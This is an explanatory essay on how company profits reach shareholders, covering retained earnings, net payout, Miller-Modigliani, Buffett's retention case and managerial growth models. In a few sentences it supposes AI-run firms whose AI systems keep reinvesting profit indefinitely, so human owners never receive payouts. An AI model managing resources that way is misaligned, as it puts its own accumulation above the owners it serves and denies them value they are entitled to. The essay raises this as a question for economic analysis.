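# Retained earnings and payouts: whether company profits reach human owners, and what AI-run firms would change

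## How a company's profit becomes money its owners can spend

Retained earnings are the part of a company's after-tax profit that it keeps instead of paying to its shareholders. A payout is money the company pays its shareholders, either as a dividend or to buy back some of their shares. Every profitable company has to split its profit between the two, and economists disagree about how much the split matters to the owners. A shareholder can spend her part of the profit only if the company pays it to her or she sells her shares to a buyer who pays her for it.

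### One company, one year

Suppose a company starts January with one asset, a machine worth $100. It has no debts, and its owners hold 110 shares. Over the year it sells $80 of goods and pays suppliers $30 and staff $34. The machine also loses $3 in value through wear, which accountants count as a cost (depreciation). That leaves $13. The company pays $3 in tax, so its profit is $10. It also spends $3 restoring the machine to its January condition, and it ends December with a machine worth $100 and $10 in the bank.

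The company has to pay its suppliers, staff, lenders and the tax office whether or not anything remains for the shareholders. Shareholders have the residual claim, which is the right to what is left after everyone else has been paid. In one sense the $10 is already theirs, since nobody else has a claim to it. But it sits in the company's bank account, and the residual claim sets no date on which shareholders may collect it.

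The board of directors can now pay a dividend, which gives every shareholder a set amount per share. It can also do a buyback, in which the company buys its own shares from shareholders who want to sell. Or it can keep the $10 as retained earnings, which may stay in the bank or pay for a second machine.

Shareholders can also receive cash when a company is liquidated. The company stops doing business, sells its assets, pays its creditors and distributes what remains to its shareholders. Some shareholders may be paid before others. In Delaware, the US state where many large American firms are incorporated, each company's founding certificate sets what holders of preferred stock receive on dissolution, under the Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*.

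The standard measure of how much a company can pay out without harming itself is free cash flow. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined this as the cash left once a company has funded every project with a positive net present value. A project has a positive net present value if its future receipts, valued in today's money, exceed its cost. If the example company can spend $4 on a project worth $5 and has no other project worth more than it costs, its free cash flow is $6.

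Analysts often compute a slightly different measure. Damodaran (2026), in *Data Update 8 for 2026*, starts with the profit in the company's accounts, adds back depreciation, subtracts what the company spent on equipment and working capital, and adjusts for borrowing and repayment. This measure subtracts everything the company reinvested, whether or not the investment was sensible. Suppose the board spends the whole $10 on a second machine that is only worth $7. By Damodaran's measure, nothing was available for the owners. By Jensen's, if no better project existed, the full $10 was available and the company wasted $3 of it. Jensen's definition is the one that matters in a dispute over whether companies keep too much, because the accounting measure falls to zero for any company that spends everything it earns, even if it spends the money badly.

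### Three things the board can do with the $10

*The Tax Consequences of Share Repurchases and Other Non-Dividend Cash Payments* (Shoven, 1987) compares a dividend with a buyback at a company ten times the size of this one. The table below makes the same comparison for the small company and adds the case in which the company pays out nothing. At the end of December the company is worth $110, or $1 a share. The table shows the results for one owner who has 11 shares, a tenth of the total, and wants $1 to spend.

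| | Company pays a $10 dividend | Company buys back $10 of shares | Company keeps the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assets afterwards | $100 | $100 | $110 |
| Shares in owners' hands | 110 | 100 | 110 |
| Price per share | about $0.91 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| How the owner gets her $1 | the dividend on 11 shares | she sells 1 share to the company | she sells 1 share to another investor |
| What she still holds | 11 shares worth $10 | 10 shares worth $10 | 10 shares worth $10 |
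| Cash from the company to all owners together | $10 | $10 | $0 |

In all three columns, she ends up with $1 in cash and $10 in shares. Economists call the $1 in the last column a homemade dividend, and a theory of why payouts don't matter depends on it.

The match assumes, among other things, that the three routes are taxed alike, and they often aren't. At the 35 percent rate in Shoven's example, shareholders owed $35 on a $100 dividend but only $1.27 on a $100 buyback, because US rules at the time treated most of the buyback money as a return of what the sellers had originally paid for their shares. Damodaran thinks changes in US tax law over the last two decades have removed much of that gap.

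The other assumption is that investors value a dollar held by the company at a dollar. Shoven expected them to value it at less because of the tax they would owe when it was eventually paid out as a dividend, and Damodaran describes how shareholders discount cash held by managers they don't trust. If the market values the retained $10 at $8, the owner's 11 shares are worth $10.80 instead of $11, and she is 20 cents worse off than with the dividend, however many shares she sells.

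How a buyback affects each owner also depends on the price. Suppose the company offers $1.25 a share and buys 8 shares instead of 10. The owners as a group still receive $10, and the company is still worth $100 afterwards. But the 102 remaining shares are worth about 98 cents each, so the sellers have gained $2 at the expense of those who stayed. According to Damodaran, buybacks at the wrong price shift wealth between shareholders without creating or destroying any. Shoven thought the shift would be small so long as every shareholder had an equal chance to sell.

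### One owner and all the owners

The table's columns differ in the bottom row, where an owner sells a share to another investor. The money comes from the buyer's bank account, not the company's. The seller can spend it, but the owners as a group, including the buyer, have no more cash than they had before the sale.

If all the owners sold their shares, buyers would have to put up $110 for the 110 shares, and they would then hold shares in a company that pays nothing. Investors can trade a company's shares for years, at rising prices, but trading alone takes no money out of the company.

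For owners as a group, then, the quantity to watch is net payout:

**Net payout = dividends + buybacks + cash paid to shareholders in takeovers − money raised by issuing new shares**

Boudoukh, Michaely and colleagues (2004) use the same sum without the takeover term in *On the Importance of Measuring Payout Yield*. A measure of payouts from companies as a whole should include that term, because when one company buys another for cash, the target's shareholders give up their shares and receive money that had been in a corporate account. Shoven pointed out that this is close to a buyback. If two firms each buy 10 percent of the other's shares, investors receive the same cash as if each firm had bought 10 percent of its own. The Federal Reserve's *Equity Issuance and Retirement* likewise groups buybacks and cash-financed takeovers as the two ways American companies retire shares. A takeover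 paid for with the buyer's newly issued shares adds nothing to the sum, because no cash leaves the companies.

Here is a small case with four companies. Over one year:

- Company A pays $10 in dividends and spends $5 on buybacks.
- Company B buys the whole of Company C from its shareholders for $20 in cash.
- Company D, which is young and growing, sells $12 of new shares to investors.
- Investors also buy and sell $500 of existing shares among themselves.

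Net payout is 10 + 5 + 20 − 12 = $23. The $500 of trading isn't counted. If A had paid its $10 dividend and sold $10 of new shares in the same month, the two would have cancelled out, even though every shareholder would have received a dividend.

Some dividends go to other companies instead of people. If Company A pays a $10 dividend and Company B owns a tenth of A, $1 goes to B and stays in the corporate sector until B pays something out. People can spend only the other $9, which reaches them directly or through their pension funds.

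Fried and Wang (2018), in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, found that companies in the S&P 500 index of large US firms paid out 96 percent of their profits from 2007 to 2016, but only 50 percent after subtracting the value of new shares they issued. They also show that the net figure depends on which new shares are counted. Companies sell some new shares to investors for cash, but by Fried and Wang's estimate they give more to employees as pay, and the employees later sell them to investors. Fried and Wang subtract both kinds, which is right for measuring how much outside investors get back on balance. It is less clearly right for measuring how much cash companies pay out to people of any kind, because an employee's sale to an investor only moves money from one person to another.

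### Who decides

In most large American companies, the board decides whether to pay a dividend. Under the Delaware Code, directors "may declare and pay dividends", but they don't have to. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 170*, a teaching note on this clause, concludes that shareholders have no right to dividends, though a company can promise them by contract to holders of preferred stock. Dividends must come out of surplus, which is the amount by which the company's net assets exceed its stated capital, or, if there is no surplus, out of the profits of the current or previous year. If the example company has stated capital of $100, it can pay its $10 and no more. Delaware companies may also pay dividends in property or in their own shares. A dividend in shares gives every owner more shares of the same company but no money to spend.

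Shareholders who want a payout that the board refuses to make have to change the board. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees* usually lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove any director or the entire board without giving a reason. The main exception is for boards whose members serve staggered terms, where shareholders generally need cause.

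Other countries give shareholders a vote on the dividend itself, with varying force. Under Britain's standard-form rules for public companies, *The Companies (Model Articles) Regulations 2008*, shareholders declare the dividend by ordinary resolution, but only after the directors have recommended an amount, which shareholders can reduce but not raise. German shareholders have more say. Under the part of the Stock Corporation Act headed *Approval and establishment of the annual accounts. Appropriation of profits*, the general meeting decides how much of the year's net income goes to stockholders and how much stays in the company, though it has to accept the accounts as they stand. Buybacks in Germany generally also need the meeting's approval, which lasts five years at most, according to Nolden, Ott and colleagues (2025) in *Shareholders Rights and Shareholder Activism 2025*. In Japan, as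 Monolith Law Office explains, the shareholders' meeting normally sets the dividend by simple majority, but a company with an outside accounting auditor can give that decision to the board in its articles.

### What an AI-run firm is

An AI-run firm here means a company in which AI systems make the investment and payout decisions in practice, whoever owns the shares. Every director of a Delaware company must be a natural person, so an AI system can't sit on the board. But the Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and chosen experts. Each quarter, a human board could approve an investment budget and a dividend (or no dividend) that an AI system had worked out and an officer had presented. The same people and pension funds could still own the company, with the same residual claim.

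Suppose such a company earns 10 percent a year on its assets and keeps all of it. The $100 becomes $259 after ten years and about $1,745 after thirty. Had the company paid out its $10 every year instead, its owners would have received $300 over the thirty years and would still own assets of $100. The owners of the company that kept everything look far richer on paper, and net payout to them has been zero. Could the human owners of AI-run firms end up holding claims that grow for ever and never pay for anything they consume? There are four views of what happens when companies keep their profits, and they point to different answers:

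- Retained profit already belongs to the owners through a higher share price, so an owner who wants cash can sell a few shares and is no worse off than if the company had paid her.
- Managers hold on to cash that the owners should have and waste a good part of it, because running a bigger company brings them more power and higher pay.
- Markets and law push the cash out in the end, through lenders, takeovers, shareholder votes and the courts.
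- AI systems in charge of a company's money might go on reinvesting it without end, and the human owners' claims would then never turn into goods.

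## The view that retained profit already belongs to owners through the share price

In *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares* (1961), Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani argued that once a company has settled its investments, the size of its dividend does not affect its value. This gave a formal basis to the idea that owners lose nothing when a company keeps its profit. They had made a similar argument about debt three years earlier, and according to Pagano's *The Modigliani-Miller Theorems* (2005), they produced the dividend proof mainly to deflect criticism of that first result.

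Most academics and financiers at first thought the dividend paper was wrong, according to the economist Douglas Diamond in Chicago Booth Review (2015). People usually believed that if a company paid too little in dividends, its share price would fall because investors who wanted income would invest elsewhere.

### The 1961 proof

The proof starts with a company that has decided what to invest this year and whose operations bring in a given amount of cash. To pay a bigger dividend without cutting that investment, the company has to raise the difference by selling new shares. If it pays a smaller dividend, it uses the leftover cash to buy back shares.

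Write the quantities for one year as follows:

- X is the cash from operations.
- I is what the company invests.
- D is the dividend it pays at the end of the year.
- S is the money it raises by selling new shares at the end of the year (negative if it buys shares back).
- V₀ is the value of all its shares at the start of the year, and V₁ is their value at the end, after the dividend and the share sale.
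- r is the yearly return that investors require.

Cash coming in must equal cash going out, so X + S = I + D, and the company must raise S = D + I − X.

Now take the people who own the shares at the start. They receive the dividend D. They also own most of the company at the end of the year, but the new shareholders own a slice of it. In a market where everyone pays a fair price, that slice is worth exactly the S that the new shareholders paid. The original owners therefore end the year with D + V₁ − S. Investors will pay a price at the start that gives them a return of r on this amount:

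**V₀ = (D + V₁ − S) / (1 + r)**

Substituting D + I − X for S gives:

**V₀ = (X − I + V₁) / (1 + r)**

The dividend has cancelled out. V₁ depends in the same way on the next year's cash flow and investment, and this continues through every later year, so no year's dividend changes what the company is worth today.

The small company from the previous section, with its $100 machine, $10 of profit and 110 shares, provides a check. Suppose it has decided to buy a second machine that costs $10 and is worth $10, and investors require a return of 10 percent a year. If it pays for the machine out of profit, it ends the year worth $110, and its value at the start was (10 − 10 + 110) / 1.1 = $100. If it pays the $10 out as a dividend, it has to sell $10 of new shares to buy the machine. It still ends the year worth $110, but the new investors own $10 of that, as 11 shares at about 91 cents each. The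 original owners have $100 in shares and $10 in cash. By the first formula, the starting value was (10 + 110 − 10) / 1.1, which is again $100.

Any owner can also undo the company's choice. The table shows two owners who each start with 11 shares, a tenth of the company. One wants $1 to spend and the other wants to save everything.

| | Company pays for the machine from profit | Company pays a $10 dividend and sells $10 of new shares |
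|---|---|---|
| Owner who wants $1 | sells 1 share, keeps 10 of 110 | keeps the dividend and 11 of 121 shares |
| What she still holds | 9.1 percent, worth $10 | 9.1 percent, worth $10 |
| Owner who wants to save | does nothing, keeps 11 of 110 | spends his $1 dividend on 1.1 new shares, holds 12.1 of 121 |
| What he holds | 10 percent, worth $11 | 10 percent, worth $11 |

Shareholders can create a homemade dividend by selling shares, or undo an actual dividend by reinvesting it. NYU Stern's *When Are Dividends Irrelevant?* gives the intuition that companies that pay more dividends offer less growth in the share price, but the total return has to be the same.

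### What the proof assumes

DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026), in *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*, give a careful statement of the conditions. Most of the list below follows theirs:

- The company's investments don't change with its dividend.
- There are no taxes. (Equal taxes on dividends and on gains from selling shares would also do.)
- Share prices reflect everything that anyone knows, including what only the managers know. Otherwise the new shareholders might pay more or less than their slice is worth.
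- Trading is free, and no investor or company is big enough to move prices.
- No company is the only source of some kind of security that investors want and can't get elsewhere.
- Investors want more wealth and don't mind whether it comes as cash or as a higher share price.

Miller and Modigliani first assumed that everyone knew the company's future profits for certain, then extended the argument to uncertain profits. Their theorem doesn't require a market in which people can insure against every possible event or write any contract they like, so it assumes less than critics sometimes suppose.

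Managers aren't on the list because the first condition already covers them. If managers with spare cash would spend it on bad projects, a smaller dividend leads to different investments, and the proof doesn't apply.

No real market meets all of these conditions, and the two economists didn't claim that any does. Pagano quotes a remark Miller made thirty years after the first paper: "showing what doesn't matter can also show, by implication, what does". Anyone who thinks a company's payouts affect its owners' wealth has to say which condition fails.

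### Why owners with different wants can agree

A company's owners want cash at different times. A retired owner may want it now, while a thirty-year-old may want none for decades. If the company had to suit its payouts to each owner, it could never satisfy them all.

Economists answer this with Fisher separation, the principle that in a good enough market, the best decision for a company doesn't depend on its owners' preferences. Suppose the example company has $4 to invest and can fund only one of two projects. The first is worth $5 today but won't bring in any cash for twenty years. The second is worth $4.50 today and pays next year. If the retired owner holds a tenth of the company, the first project adds 10 cents to the value of her shares and the second adds 5. Even if she needs cash soon, she does better if the company picks the first project and she sells some shares at the higher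 price. The thirty-year-old wants the first project too, so the managers only have to work out which project is worth more.

This is a strong argument for leaving payout decisions to the company, because an owner who needs cash can sell shares to get it. It assumes she can sell at a fair price. DeAngelo and Karpoff note that the principle generally fails when some investors know more than others, since an owner who needs cash may then have to sell for less than her shares are worth. It also fails when owners care about how the company makes its money, such as whether it pollutes. They still think maximizing value for owners is a sensible task to give managers, partly because owners would otherwise fight to have the company tailored to their own preferences.

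The principle also assumes that each company is too small to affect market prices. That is reasonable when one company stops paying out profit and its owners sell shares to investors who have money from elsewhere. It is little help in predicting what would happen if most companies stopped paying at once.

### Buffett's case for keeping the money

The best-known practical defence of retaining profit comes from Warren Buffett, who ran the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway for sixty years. The company paid no dividend, and he explained why in his letter to shareholders for 2012, addressing owners who wanted one.

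He said a company deciding how to use its profits should look first for good projects in its existing businesses, then for acquisitions that would make its owners richer per share, then for chances to buy back its own stock at well below what it is worth. He admitted that managers misjudge these choices, and cited his own twenty years of wasted effort in Berkshire's original textile business. But he thought Berkshire's acquisitions overall had left shareholders far wealthier than dividends or buybacks would have.

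Then he worked an example. Two people each own half of a business with a net worth of $2 million. It earns 12 percent a year on that net worth and can earn the same on anything it reinvests. Outsiders are always willing to buy shares at 125 percent of net worth, so each half is worth $1.25 million. In one plan, the business pays out a third of its earnings, which gives each owner $40,000 in the first year. In the other it pays nothing, and each owner sells 3.2 percent of his or her shares every year, which also brings in $40,000 at first. Ten years later the position is as follows:

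| | Dividend of a third of earnings | Sale of 3.2 percent of shares a year |
|---|---|---|
| Net worth of the business | $4,317,850 | $6,211,696 |
| Each owner's stake | 50 percent | 36.12 percent |
| Market value of that stake | $2,698,656 | $2,804,425 |
| Each owner's cash in the coming year | $86,357 | about $89,700 |

The owners who sell shares end up with about 4 percent more wealth and 4 percent more yearly cash.

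Buffett's example doesn't apply Miller and Modigliani's theorem, although O'Reilly's *Dividends*, a book chapter, presents Berkshire's policy alongside the theorem as if it did. Under the theorem, the two plans would leave owners equally well off. In Buffett's example they don't, because shares sell for 125 percent of the business's net worth. If the dividend and the share sale both happen at the end of the first year, the business has $2.24 million in net worth before either one. If it pays the dividend, each owner has $40,000 in cash and shares worth $1.35 million. If it doesn't, each owner has $1.4 million in shares and can sell $40,000 of them. Retention is worth $10,000 more to each owner, because every dollar left in the business sells for $1.25.

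If outsiders paid exactly net worth, the two plans would give the same result. If they paid only 80 percent of net worth, each owner would be $8,000 worse off under retention. So the example shows that a company should keep its profits when it can invest them unusually well and investors recognize this. Buffett said this too, and defended the two assumptions as reasonable for Berkshire, though not assured. He promised to reconsider the policy if either got materially worse.

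His other two arguments don't depend on the premium in the same way. A dividend gives all 600,000 shareholders cash in the same proportion, though many are saving and would rather have none, whereas selling shares lets each owner choose an amount. A taxpaying shareholder also owed tax on the whole dividend but only on the gain from a sale. He cited his own holdings as well. Over seven years he had given away about 4¼ percent of his Berkshire shares annually, yet the book value of his remaining shares rose from $28.2 billion to $40.2 billion.

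### What Berkshire has paid since

Berkshire has since returned a good deal of money through buybacks. Its biggest year was 2021, at $27 billion, according to The Business Times' *Berkshire ramps up buybacks under new CEO Greg Abel* (2026). Abel became chief executive in January 2026. Berkshire bought $4.8 billion of its shares in the first half of that year, $9.6 billion between July and September, and about $2 billion in October. The July to September total was its largest for any quarter and equaled about 75% of its operating profit for those months.

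Whether the buybacks continue depends on the share price. Schmal, Köhler and Stephan (2026) explain in *Berkshire Hathaway-Aktie legt dennoch zu* that the chief executive may approve buybacks after consulting the chairman, but only if he believes the shares trade below what the company is worth. Funk (2026) reported in November, in *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock*, that the buying had probably stopped because the price of a Class A share had climbed past $878,000. Under this rule, the company pays owners least when their shares look most expensive. That is consistent with Buffett's argument, since an owner who wants cash then can sell to somebody else at a good price.

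Berkshire still holds more than $350 billion in cash, and whether that amount grew between July and September depends on how it is counted. Funk put the cash at $377.4 billion at the end of September, up from $365.5 billion at the end of June. The Business Times gave $356.9 billion, down from $380.2 billion six months earlier. The lower figure leaves out government debt that Berkshire had bought but not yet paid for, according to Financial Express' *Why is Berkshire spending $9.6 billion buying its own shares* (2026), and on that count the cash fell 2.2 percent over the quarter.

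The stock market valued Berkshire at $1.21 trillion in early November. If all its owners followed the selling plan and sold 3.2 percent of their shares in a year, they would need roughly $39 billion from buyers. The company itself spent about $16.4 billion buying back shares in the first ten months of 2026, so other investors would have to put up most of the rest.

### The option that the proof leaves out

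The equation X + S = I + D in the 1961 proof implicitly assumes that the company can only invest its cash in the projects already chosen or pay it out. Rearranged as D − S = X − I, it shows that the company's net payment to shareholders equals its free cash flow. Under this assumption, shareholders receive all of the free cash flow every year, however the company splits the total between dividends and share sales.

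The main criticism in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem* (DeAngelo and DeAngelo, 2006) is that Miller and Modigliani's assumptions don't allow a company to be stingy with payouts. Their theorem therefore can't answer the question they asked, which was whether companies with generous payouts sell for more than companies with stingy ones.

To see what changes, let the company put some of its free cash flow in the bank. Call that amount K. Now X + S = I + D + K, and the value of the company at the start of the year becomes:

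**V₀ = (X − I − K + V₁) / (1 + r)**

Retained profit reduces what owners receive this year. Owners lose nothing if it raises V₁ by the same amount, which depends on whether investors at the end of the year expect the company to pay the money out later. Applying the formula to each later year shows that the company's value equals the present value of its net payouts, which can be less than the present value of its earnings.

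Suppose a company has free cash flow of $10 a year for ever, and investors require a 10 percent annual return. If it pays out everything, its shares are worth $100. Suppose instead that it pays out $6 a year and puts $4 in the bank, and investors know it will never pay out the $4 or any interest on it. Its assets grow every year, and its accounts look better than if it had paid out everything. But its shares are worth only $60, because $6 a year is all that shareholders will ever receive.

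DeAngelo and DeAngelo conclude that payout decisions matter in the same way investment decisions do. To make owners as rich as possible, a company has to choose only projects worth more than they cost and also pay out what those projects bring in. In *Payout Policy Pedagogy* (2007), a follow-up on how to teach the subject, they call this rule "full payout" and argue that it holds even if managers have no selfish motives. They also think it resolves the problem Black (1976) raised in *The Dividend Puzzle*. Black found dividends harder to explain the more closely he looked at them, partly because US shareholders then paid lower effective tax rates on price gains than on dividends. The DeAngelos reply that the puzzle comes from applying Miller and Modigliani's theorem to the choice between paying out profit and keeping it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

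Diamond defends the original paper. He is sure that Miller and Modigliani would have called holding extra cash an investment decision, since the company is choosing to invest in cash over something else. On that reading, investment (I) has changed, so the theorem's first condition no longer holds and nothing in the 1961 paper is wrong. When activist shareholders pressed Apple, Microsoft and Cisco to return cash, he thought the dispute was really about whether cash was a wise investment. Handley (2008), in *Dividend policy*, also tried to reconcile the two sides, drawing on buybacks and agency costs.

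Diamond seems right about what the theorem says, but his defence concedes that it does not assure shareholders of the full value their company generates. Whether we call the banked $4 a bad investment or a bad payout policy, they hold $60 of shares in a company that generates $100 of value. The theorem applies to a company that pays a small dividend and buys back shares with the rest, but not to one that simply keeps the money.

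### Whether retention at the market return is harmless

Magni (2009), in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, replied that what matters is how much the retained money earns, not retention itself. If a company invests the money at the return shareholders could get elsewhere for the same risk, they should be indifferent between having it now and having it later.

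In his proof, he subtracts each year's free cash flow from that year's dividend. A negative difference means the company kept money back, and a positive one means it paid out more than its free cash flow. He shows that payout policy makes no difference to the company's value if and only if the present values of these differences add up to zero.

Suppose a company keeps $10 that it could have paid out at the end of the first year, earns 10 percent on it, and pays an extra $11 at the end of the second. If the required return is 10 percent, the $10 the owners didn't receive is worth $9.09 today (10/1.1), and so is the extra $11 (11/1.21), so the owners have lost nothing. Individual investments can earn more or less than 10 percent, as long as the good and bad ones balance out.

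This improves on the 1961 proof because it allows for companies that keep cash for years. But the example depends on the $11 paid at the end. Magni's company has a liquidation date, and he notes that the last payment must equal everything the company kept back, plus the returns on it. Without that payment, the sum is −$9.09, even though the company invested the money at the market return. A fair return inside the company is worth something to shareholders only if the company pays it out, and Magni says his condition means distributing the full present value of free cash flow.

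He regards the fixed closing date as a harmless simplification, and it probably is for a company that will pay some day. If the company keeps the same $10 until year thirty, it must then pay about $159, which is still worth $9.09 today. If it waits until year one hundred, it must pay about $125,000, which is also worth $9.09 today. The sum is zero no matter how late the company pays. But if it never pays, the sum is −$9.09, however large the balance in its accounts becomes.

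The same test applies to the AI-run firm in the previous section that kept all its profits and turned $100 into about $1,745 over thirty years. If it pays its owners the $1,745 in year thirty, that payment was worth $100 at the outset, and in present value they have done as well as the owners of a firm that paid $10 every year and still has its original $100. If it keeps reinvesting, the comparison moves to a later date, but the owners still need the firm to pay them at some point.

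Magni and the DeAngelos therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. He quotes them as saying that the timing of payouts doesn't matter as long as managers distribute the full present value. He does find retention important for control. When a company raises money by selling shares, the new investors decide what return they will demand, but when it keeps its own cash, the managers alone determine what that cash earns. That gives them room to waste it, which is the subject of the next view.

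### What an owner can get by selling

If a company won't pay a dividend, an owner can make a homemade one by selling some of her shares. It may seem, then, that she doesn't need to care whether the company ever pays.

DeAngelo and Karpoff reply that a company that wants to make its owners as rich as possible has to distribute the full present value of its free cash flow over its life. It may do so early or late, and it may pay shareholders or swap some of their shares for debt and pay the lenders. But if investors expect it to distribute less, the shares are worth less, and an owner who sells can only get what they are worth. In the example above, a tenth of the company's free cash flow is worth $10, but a tenth of its shares sells for $6. The total value is the same whether the owner sells her shares all at once or a few at a time. Borrowing against them doesn't help, because they are only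 worth $6 as security for the loan.

This assumes that buyers price shares sensibly. A later section covers the separate question of whether a share that never pays out could keep its value because each buyer expects to find another buyer.

In Buffett's example, the two original owners raise about $1.18 million between them over ten years by selling shares. All of it comes from outsiders, who by then own about 28 percent of a business that has never paid its owners anything. The original owners have done well, but by DeAngelo and Karpoff's reasoning, the outsiders paid a sensible price only if the business will one day distribute what it has accumulated, to them or to whoever buys their shares. Buffett told Berkshire's shareholders in his letter when the company would reconsider its policy, but he set no date for a payout.

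## The view that managers keep profits owners should have

Warren Buffett owned a large part of Berkshire Hathaway, so if he invested its profits badly, he bore much of the loss himself. Most managers of large companies own very little of the businesses they run. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that this was already normal among America's biggest companies, and that most of the owners had lost control of them. Later economists argued that managers use this freedom to keep profits that would benefit the owners more if paid out.

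### What Berle and Means counted

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, had already published the figures behind the claim. He listed the 200 largest American railroads, utilities and industrial companies at the end of 1929, which held nearly half the wealth of all the country's companies outside finance. For each one, he tried to find out who could actually choose most of the board, whether or not they owned many shares.

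| Who controlled the company | How Means recognized it | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owners | a small group held about 80 percent or more | 6% | 4% |
| Majority owners | a group held more than half | 5% | 2% |
| Holders of a legal device | a small investment carried most of the votes | 21% | 22% |
| Minority owners | a group held roughly 20 to 50 percent | 23% | 14% |
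| Managers | no known holding above 5 percent | 44% | 58% |

The remaining 1 percent were in receivership. If the largest holding was between 5 and 20 percent, Means usually counted the company as half minority-controlled and half management-controlled. The legal devices included non-voting shares and chains of holding companies. The Van Sweringen brothers used one such chain to control eight large railroads with more than $2 billion in assets on an investment of less than $20 million.

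The Pennsylvania Railroad was an extreme case of management control. Its largest shareholder had about a third of 1 percent of the shares, and the twenty largest together had 2.7 percent. A shareholder with such a small stake could ignore the yearly election of directors, attend and cast a vote that hardly counted, or sign a proxy giving the vote to a committee the existing managers had picked. Managers could therefore practically choose their own successors.

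Shareholders did sometimes revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana, forced out its chairman after an expensive campaign for other shareholders' votes. Means wondered whether a man with less money and prestige could have done it.

Means compared the change to the industrial revolution. Factories had made workers dependent on whoever ran them, and he thought large corporations were making owners' wealth dependent on other people in the same way. According to Bratton's *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, one of the book's two main lines of thought responds by treating managers as trustees who should use their powers for the shareholders' benefit. The book also warned that managers had escaped pressure from the public as well as from stockholders, as Mizruchi (2004) points out in *Berle and Means revisited*. Dissent's *The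 Corporation in America* summarizes the book's view of owners as passive, with no real power except to sell their shares. That power is weak if buyers also expect the managers to waste money.

### Doubts about the count

Means admitted that many of his classifications were careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies. For others he relied on newspaper reports, and for some on what people on Wall Street generally believed. He also counted a company as management-controlled if its main shareholder was a company that was itself management-controlled, which raised the number in that category.

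*Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) reviews three more recent challenges. Leslie Hannah argued that in 1900 families still controlled much of American business, and that Britain had gone further in separating ownership from control. Cheffins and Bank reply that he missed many of the American companies whose shares traded on the market at the time. Hannah also accepted that personal control declined quickly in the 1920s, so he mostly disputes when the change happened. João Santos and Adrienne Rumble found that American banks vote large blocks of shares through their trust businesses. Clifford Holderness found that most public companies in his sample had at least one large shareholder.

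Holderness's finding that large shareholders are common matters most for payouts, because a shareholder with a large stake has the votes and the motive to press for payouts. Cheffins and Bank conclude that ownership and management of American companies were never completely separate, but that large shareholders are less common than Holderness suggests. They also conclude that Berle and Means's account is still a reasonable starting point.

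Even if Means had classified every company correctly, his figures would show only that many managers were free to keep profits. He collected no data on payouts, and managers whom nobody can remove may still run a company well. Anyone making the argument also has to explain why managers would want to keep the money.

### Managers who want growth

In the 1950s and 1960s several economists proposed that managers want their companies to grow. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces part of this idea to letters between William Baumol and John Kenneth Galbraith. In January 1958 Baumol sent Galbraith a paper suggesting that the managers of large companies try to maximize sales revenue. Galbraith replied that the paper contradicted itself, because its managers cared about sales when they set prices and about profit when they invested. Baumol conceded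 that revenue and profit couldn't both come first, and settled on a compromise in which managers maximize revenue as long as profit stays above some minimum.

He gave two main reasons. A company with falling sales loses market power and puts off customers, retailers and investors. And managers' pay and responsibilities depend more directly on the company's size than on its profit.

Galbraith took up the idea in *The New Industrial State* (1967). He thought a large company was really run by a group he called the technostructure, whose members care most about their independence. Losses threaten that independence because outsiders may then interfere. Once profit is high enough to keep outsiders away, more of it does little for the group, since "high revenues accrue to others", but growth brings its members higher salaries and easier promotion.

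If these economists are right, managers have a use other than dividends for every dollar of profit above the minimum. Carl Kaysen wrote in 1965 that managers who pursue growth would generally keep more of their earnings and pay lower dividends than managers who maximize profit.

### What growth costs the owners

Robin Marris worked out this trade-off most fully, in *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (1963) and his book *The Economic Theory of Managerial Capitalism* (1964). In his model, managers maximize the growth of the company's capital instead of its sales. Retained earnings are central to the model because profit that a company keeps adds directly to its capital.

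A simplified version of his model needs only three quantities:

- p is the company's yearly profit as a percentage of its assets.
- g is the rate at which its assets grow each year.
- r is the yearly return its owners require.

Suppose the company neither borrows nor sells new shares, so it has to pay for all its growth out of profit. For each dollar of assets it earns p, keeps g and pays out p − g. Next year it has 1 + g dollars of assets, so its payout is also larger by the fraction g, and the same happens every year after that. A payout that starts at p − g a year from now and grows at g for ever is worth this much today to owners who require a return of r:

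**Value per dollar of assets = (p − g) / (r − g)**

The formula works only if g is below r. If p always equals r, the value is $1 at any such growth rate. This is the case from the previous section, where retaining profits does no harm because they earn the market return.

In Marris's model, managers eventually have to accept a lower profit rate to keep growing the company. Patrick McNutt explains that growth requires the company to keep developing products, which lowers its return beyond some point. Koutsoyiannis (1975) adds that the management team's skills also limit how fast the company can expand.

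Suppose the owners require 10 percent and the profit rate is 12% − 5g², with g written as a decimal. Growth of 2 percent then reduces the profit rate by 5 × 0.02², or 0.2 percentage points. Growth of 6 percent reduces it by 1.8 points. A company that starts with $100 of assets has these choices:

| Growth per year | Profit rate | Payout in the first year | Value of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0% | $12.00 | $120.00 |
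| 2% | 11.8% | $9.80 | $122.50 |
| 4% | 11.2% | $7.20 | $120.00 |
| 6% | 10.2% | $4.20 | $105.00 |
| 8% | 8.8% | $0.80 | $40.00 |
| about 8.4% | about 8.4% | $0 | $0 |

The owners do best if the company grows at about 2.3 percent. At 6 percent they have lost about $17.50, because the last few points of growth reduced the profit on everything the company owns. They might not notice the loss, since the company still earns 10.2 percent on its assets, which is more than they require, and its shares still sell for more than its assets cost.

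A company growing at about 8.4 percent a year needs all its profit to keep growing. Its assets grow from $100 to about $1,140 in thirty years. A company growing at 2 percent has only $181 of assets by then, but it has paid its owners about $398. If investors are certain that the faster company will never change its policy, its shares are worth nothing from the start, however large it becomes. The shares are worth something if investors think somebody might take control, cut its growth and start paying the owners.

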